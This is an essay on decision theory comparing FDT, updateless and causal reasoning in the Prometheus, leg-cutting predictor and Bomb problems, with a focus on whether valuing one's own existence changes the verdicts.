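A commenter under Heighn's post asked how you can have a utility function that values existence if you don't exist. Philosophers have long disputed a similar question in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. Some think that a person with a good life is better off than if she had never existed. Others argue that this would make never existing worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

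If nobody can benefit from being created, the people Prometheus made have no advantage over the people he didn't make. We can then compare only how well people do once they exist, and two-boxers do better by $100. So you can recommend taking both boxes without updating on your existence, by denying that a world without you is worse for you.

A conscious simulation complicates this, because it already exists when Prometheus decides. If it regards the real person's life as a continuation of its own, creating that person might benefit someone after all.

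A world could also be better for having you in it without being better *for you*. HonoreDB seems to have this in mind when they say they score the universe higher for having them in it. A total utilitarian, who adds up everybody's well-being, would agree if your life is a good one. A commenter said that total utilitarians should take one box and average utilitarians should take both, but for an average utilitarian the answer depends on how happy you are. You should take one box if you are happier than average, because your existence raises the average, and both if you are much less happy than average.

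If you care about everyone equally, it also matters who would have lived in your place. Suppose that whenever Prometheus rejects an embryo, he creates somebody just as happy who takes one box. If your policy is to take one box, either you or your replacement gets $100. If your policy is to take both, there is a 99% chance that your replacement gets $100 and a 1% chance that you get $200, for an average of $101. Taking both is therefore $1 better. *V* doesn't affect the comparison, because someone equally happy exists either way.

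Clara can't avoid this dispute, even though she has no view about what an unrealised branch is. She can write down a branch where she was never born without asking whether it exists, but she still has to decide how good that branch is.

### A leg in exchange for waking up

Bentham's Bulldog devised two cases in which the predictor asks for much more than $100. In the earlier one, published under the name omnizoid, a predictor creates only people he expects to cut off their own legs, though doing so benefits nobody. Heighn, in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3*, adds an assumption the case needs, that existing without legs is worse than existing with them but better than not existing.

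Heighn, in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, accepts that people who follow FDT would cut off their legs, arguing that the decision happens more than once because your procedure also makes it in the predictor's head before you exist. omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, answers that you make decisions only after you exist, and by then nothing you do can make you not exist. A commenter thought that much of the disagreement was about whether you can be wrong about your own existence. omnizoid's argument works if you can be certain that you aren't the predictor's simulation, and fails otherwise.

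In the 2026 version, everyone in the world is deeply asleep. A predictor simulates you and guesses whether, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and wakes you only if he predicts that you will cut it off. This is a better test than the earlier case because the sleeper already exists. Hardly anyone doubts that waking up can benefit a sleeping person, so you can't avoid the problem by denying that creating people benefits them.

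Let *W* be the value of waking and *L* the value of the leg, with sleeping forever worth 0. If you would cut off the leg, the predictor will probably wake you, so that policy is worth 0.999 × (*W* − *L*). If you would keep it, he will wake you only by mistake, so that policy is worth 0.001 × *W*. Cutting is the better policy whenever *L* is below about 0.999*W*. For example, if waking is worth 100 and the leg 20, cutting is worth 79.92 and keeping the leg is worth 0.1.

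If you update, you keep the leg. You have been awake for thirty years, and cutting would cost you 20 and gain you nothing.

If you think you may be the simulation, CDT gives a third answer. For simplicity, we can ignore the predictor's mistakes and assume you expect to cut off your leg. You are then equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, keeping the leg means the real person never wakes, which loses *W* − *L* because you expect her to cut off her own leg after waking. If you are the real person, keeping the leg saves *L*. Under CDT, you should therefore cut only if *L* is less than half of *W*.

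If the leg is worth more than half as much as waking, CDT has no stable answer. If you expect to keep the leg, the predictor never wakes the real person, so you must be the simulation, and you should cut to wake her. But if you expect to cut, you should keep the leg. Choosing at random helps only if the predictor can't foresee the result, and this predictor is hardly ever wrong.

Caring weights again give the same result as not updating, unless you don't care at all about worlds where you never wake. You would then compare only the lives you might have after waking, and would keep the leg because 100 is more than 80. But you would also not have cared, while asleep, whether anyone woke you.

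### Bomb

MacAskill's case against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* begins with a problem called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right box, which is empty, costs $100. Taking the left box is free, but it contains a live bomb that will slowly burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She makes one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left one.

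You are the last person in the universe and will never encounter another predictor. (It's unclear what you would do with $100, so it may be better to think of the payment as some other small loss.)

If you update on seeing the bomb, you take the right box. MacAskill appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest utility whenever you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will bring you. FDT violates this principle because it recommends taking the box with the bomb.

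If you don't update, a policy of taking the right box costs you $100, while a policy of taking the left box gives you a 10^−24 chance of burning to death. Heighn points out that the left box is better unless you would pay more than about $10^26 to avoid that death. That is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

A commenter under MacAskill's critique pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box, so the predictor will leave the left box empty. You would then see a bomb only if she had made a mistake, and your choice on seeing one would have no effect on her prediction. Under UDT you should then take the right box, which is also what everyone else recommends. MacAskill's result follows only if the simulation sees a bomb too.

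In that case, you may be the simulation, and CDT recommends whichever box you already expect to take. If you expect to take the left box, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so you are almost certainly the simulation and should take the left box to make the predictor leave the bomb out. If you expect to take the right box, you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Taking the left box would then mean an even chance of burning to death for an even chance of saving $100, so you should take the right one.

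This assumes the simulation cares about the real person. If it cares only about itself, it has no reason to take the left box, and you should take the right one in case you are real. eva_ thinks ghosts, the models that mistake themselves for real people, would take the bomb anyway, but isn't sure how they would decide to.

Another commenter objected that the note is more likely to be false than the predictor is to be wrong. That seems right, since almost any way of being deceived is more likely than a one in a trillion trillion error. If you are someone who takes the left box, you have strong evidence that the bomb isn't real. But this only gives you a reason to doubt the story, and MacAskill can stipulate that you are certain of it.

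Caring weights could justify taking the right box if you cared much more about the branch with the bomb than about the others. Suppose you have always planned to take the left box, and would pay $10 million to avoid burning to death. The branch where you see a bomb has an original weight of 10^−24. You would have a reason to change your plan only if you cared about this branch more than 10^19 times as much as its original weight implies. Ben, who cares ten times as much about his own world as about any other, would still take the left box.

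### Which verdicts depend on valuing your existence

| | Prometheus | Leg, 2026 version | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| You update | take both boxes | keep the leg | take the right box |
| You don't update | take one box if *V* is above −$99 | cut if *L* is below 0.999*W* | take the left box if death costs less than $10^26 |
| You may be the simulation, and use CDT | take one box if *V* is above 0 | cut if *L* is below 0.5*W*; otherwise there is no stable answer | take whichever box you expect to take |
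| You use caring weights | as if you didn't update, unless a world without you is no worse | as if you didn't update, unless worlds where you never wake don't count | as if you didn't update, unless you favour the branch with the bomb by a factor of 10^19 |

Only the Prometheus column depends on the value of coming into existence. If creating a person can't benefit her and doesn't make the world better, then the argument for taking one box disappears, as do the arguments for cutting off your legs in omnizoid's original version and for having a child in Schwarz's. In the other two columns, somebody already exists and has a life to gain or lose, so defenders of FDT can't use population ethics to avoid the leg case or Bomb.

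HonoreDB's argument would be weak even if existence were very valuable, because evolution doesn't respond to your decision. Valuing existence also doesn't justify accepting every demand. In a variant by the commenter Aris Katsaris, you choose between horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose the mutilation. If the demand is bad enough, *V* is negative for people who comply, and they would be better off never having existed.

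### Judging the branch or the policy

*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, an earlier post by omnizoid, states the critics' main argument, which is that once you are in a situation, you care about the utility you can still get, not the average outcome for people like you. Schwarz makes the same point about someone whose blackmailer wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under FDT, this person should not pay, because blackmailers avoid people who refuse. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

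The critics are right that if a person is already awake with both legs and keeps them, the predictor has made a mistake and nothing bad happens to her. Heighn argues that you can't separate the best kind of agent to be from the best thing to do, because the only way to be an agent who does something is to do it. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that she gains anything by cutting.

MacAskill thinks you can evaluate acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. It may therefore be best to be someone who would cut off her leg, even though cutting it off is wrong. This is consistent, but it means the right theory of how to act can require something you should earlier have hoped you would never do.

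Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, proposes that a decision problem should specify a reliable way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole arrangement. The arrangement in Bomb almost never puts a person who takes the left box in front of a bomb. Demski thinks we can insist on counting the other outcomes because MacAskill mentions them in describing the problem. MacAskill could reply that he mentions them only to explain how you came to be in the situation.

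The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT defends these policies by comparing predictors to players in a game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal splits, so proposers learn to make fairer offers. Like Omega, a proposer who avoids being greedy is acting on a prediction of how the other player would respond to an offer that is never made.

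On this view, Bomb resembles a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. An attack leaves him worse off if the company refuses, so he attacks only if he predicts that it will pay. A company that never pays loses its data only when he predicts wrongly, which happens once in a trillion trillion times. Nobody would find this policy bizarre, although paying would have been cheaper in that one case.

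The comparison makes FDT's advice much less strange, but it also gives the criminal a reason to avoid companies that refuse, whereas the predictor in MacAskill's Bomb case has no apparent motive. A commenter under Heighn's post points out that she seems to be doing her best not to kill you, since she puts the bomb only in the box she thinks you won't take. Refusing may also deter other criminals, who will notice whether the company pays. MacAskill excluded such benefits by making you the last person in the universe.

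Calling the predictor a player doesn't show that you should stick to the policy when it goes wrong. A standard approach in game theory rejects threats that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. On that approach, a company that cares only about its data will pay, and the criminal can predict this. The proposer of pragmatic FDT accepts that critics judge the branch and defenders judge the policy, and doesn't think the word "rational" settles which side is correct.

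Refusing also works differently in the leg case, because the predictor leaves you asleep if you refuse to cut off your leg, whereas a blackmailer leaves you alone if you refuse to pay, which is what you want. A reputation for refusing would help only if the predictor wanted people awake for reasons of his own and might settle for less than a leg. Aris Katsaris imagines parents who have a child only because they are nearly certain that he will become a jihadi. A commenter argued that people as a group should refuse such parents, so that nobody tries this, even if each child would do better by complying. Whether that would work depends on what the parents would do instead.

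Schwarz suggests that you could also get the benefits of these policies by changing what you want rather than your decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse a blackmailer under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Someone who felt so indebted to the predictor for waking her that she would rather lose a leg than cheat him would cut it off under CDT, and he would wake her. She would get what she wants even in the branch where she has to cut off her leg, though most people would probably not want to become her.
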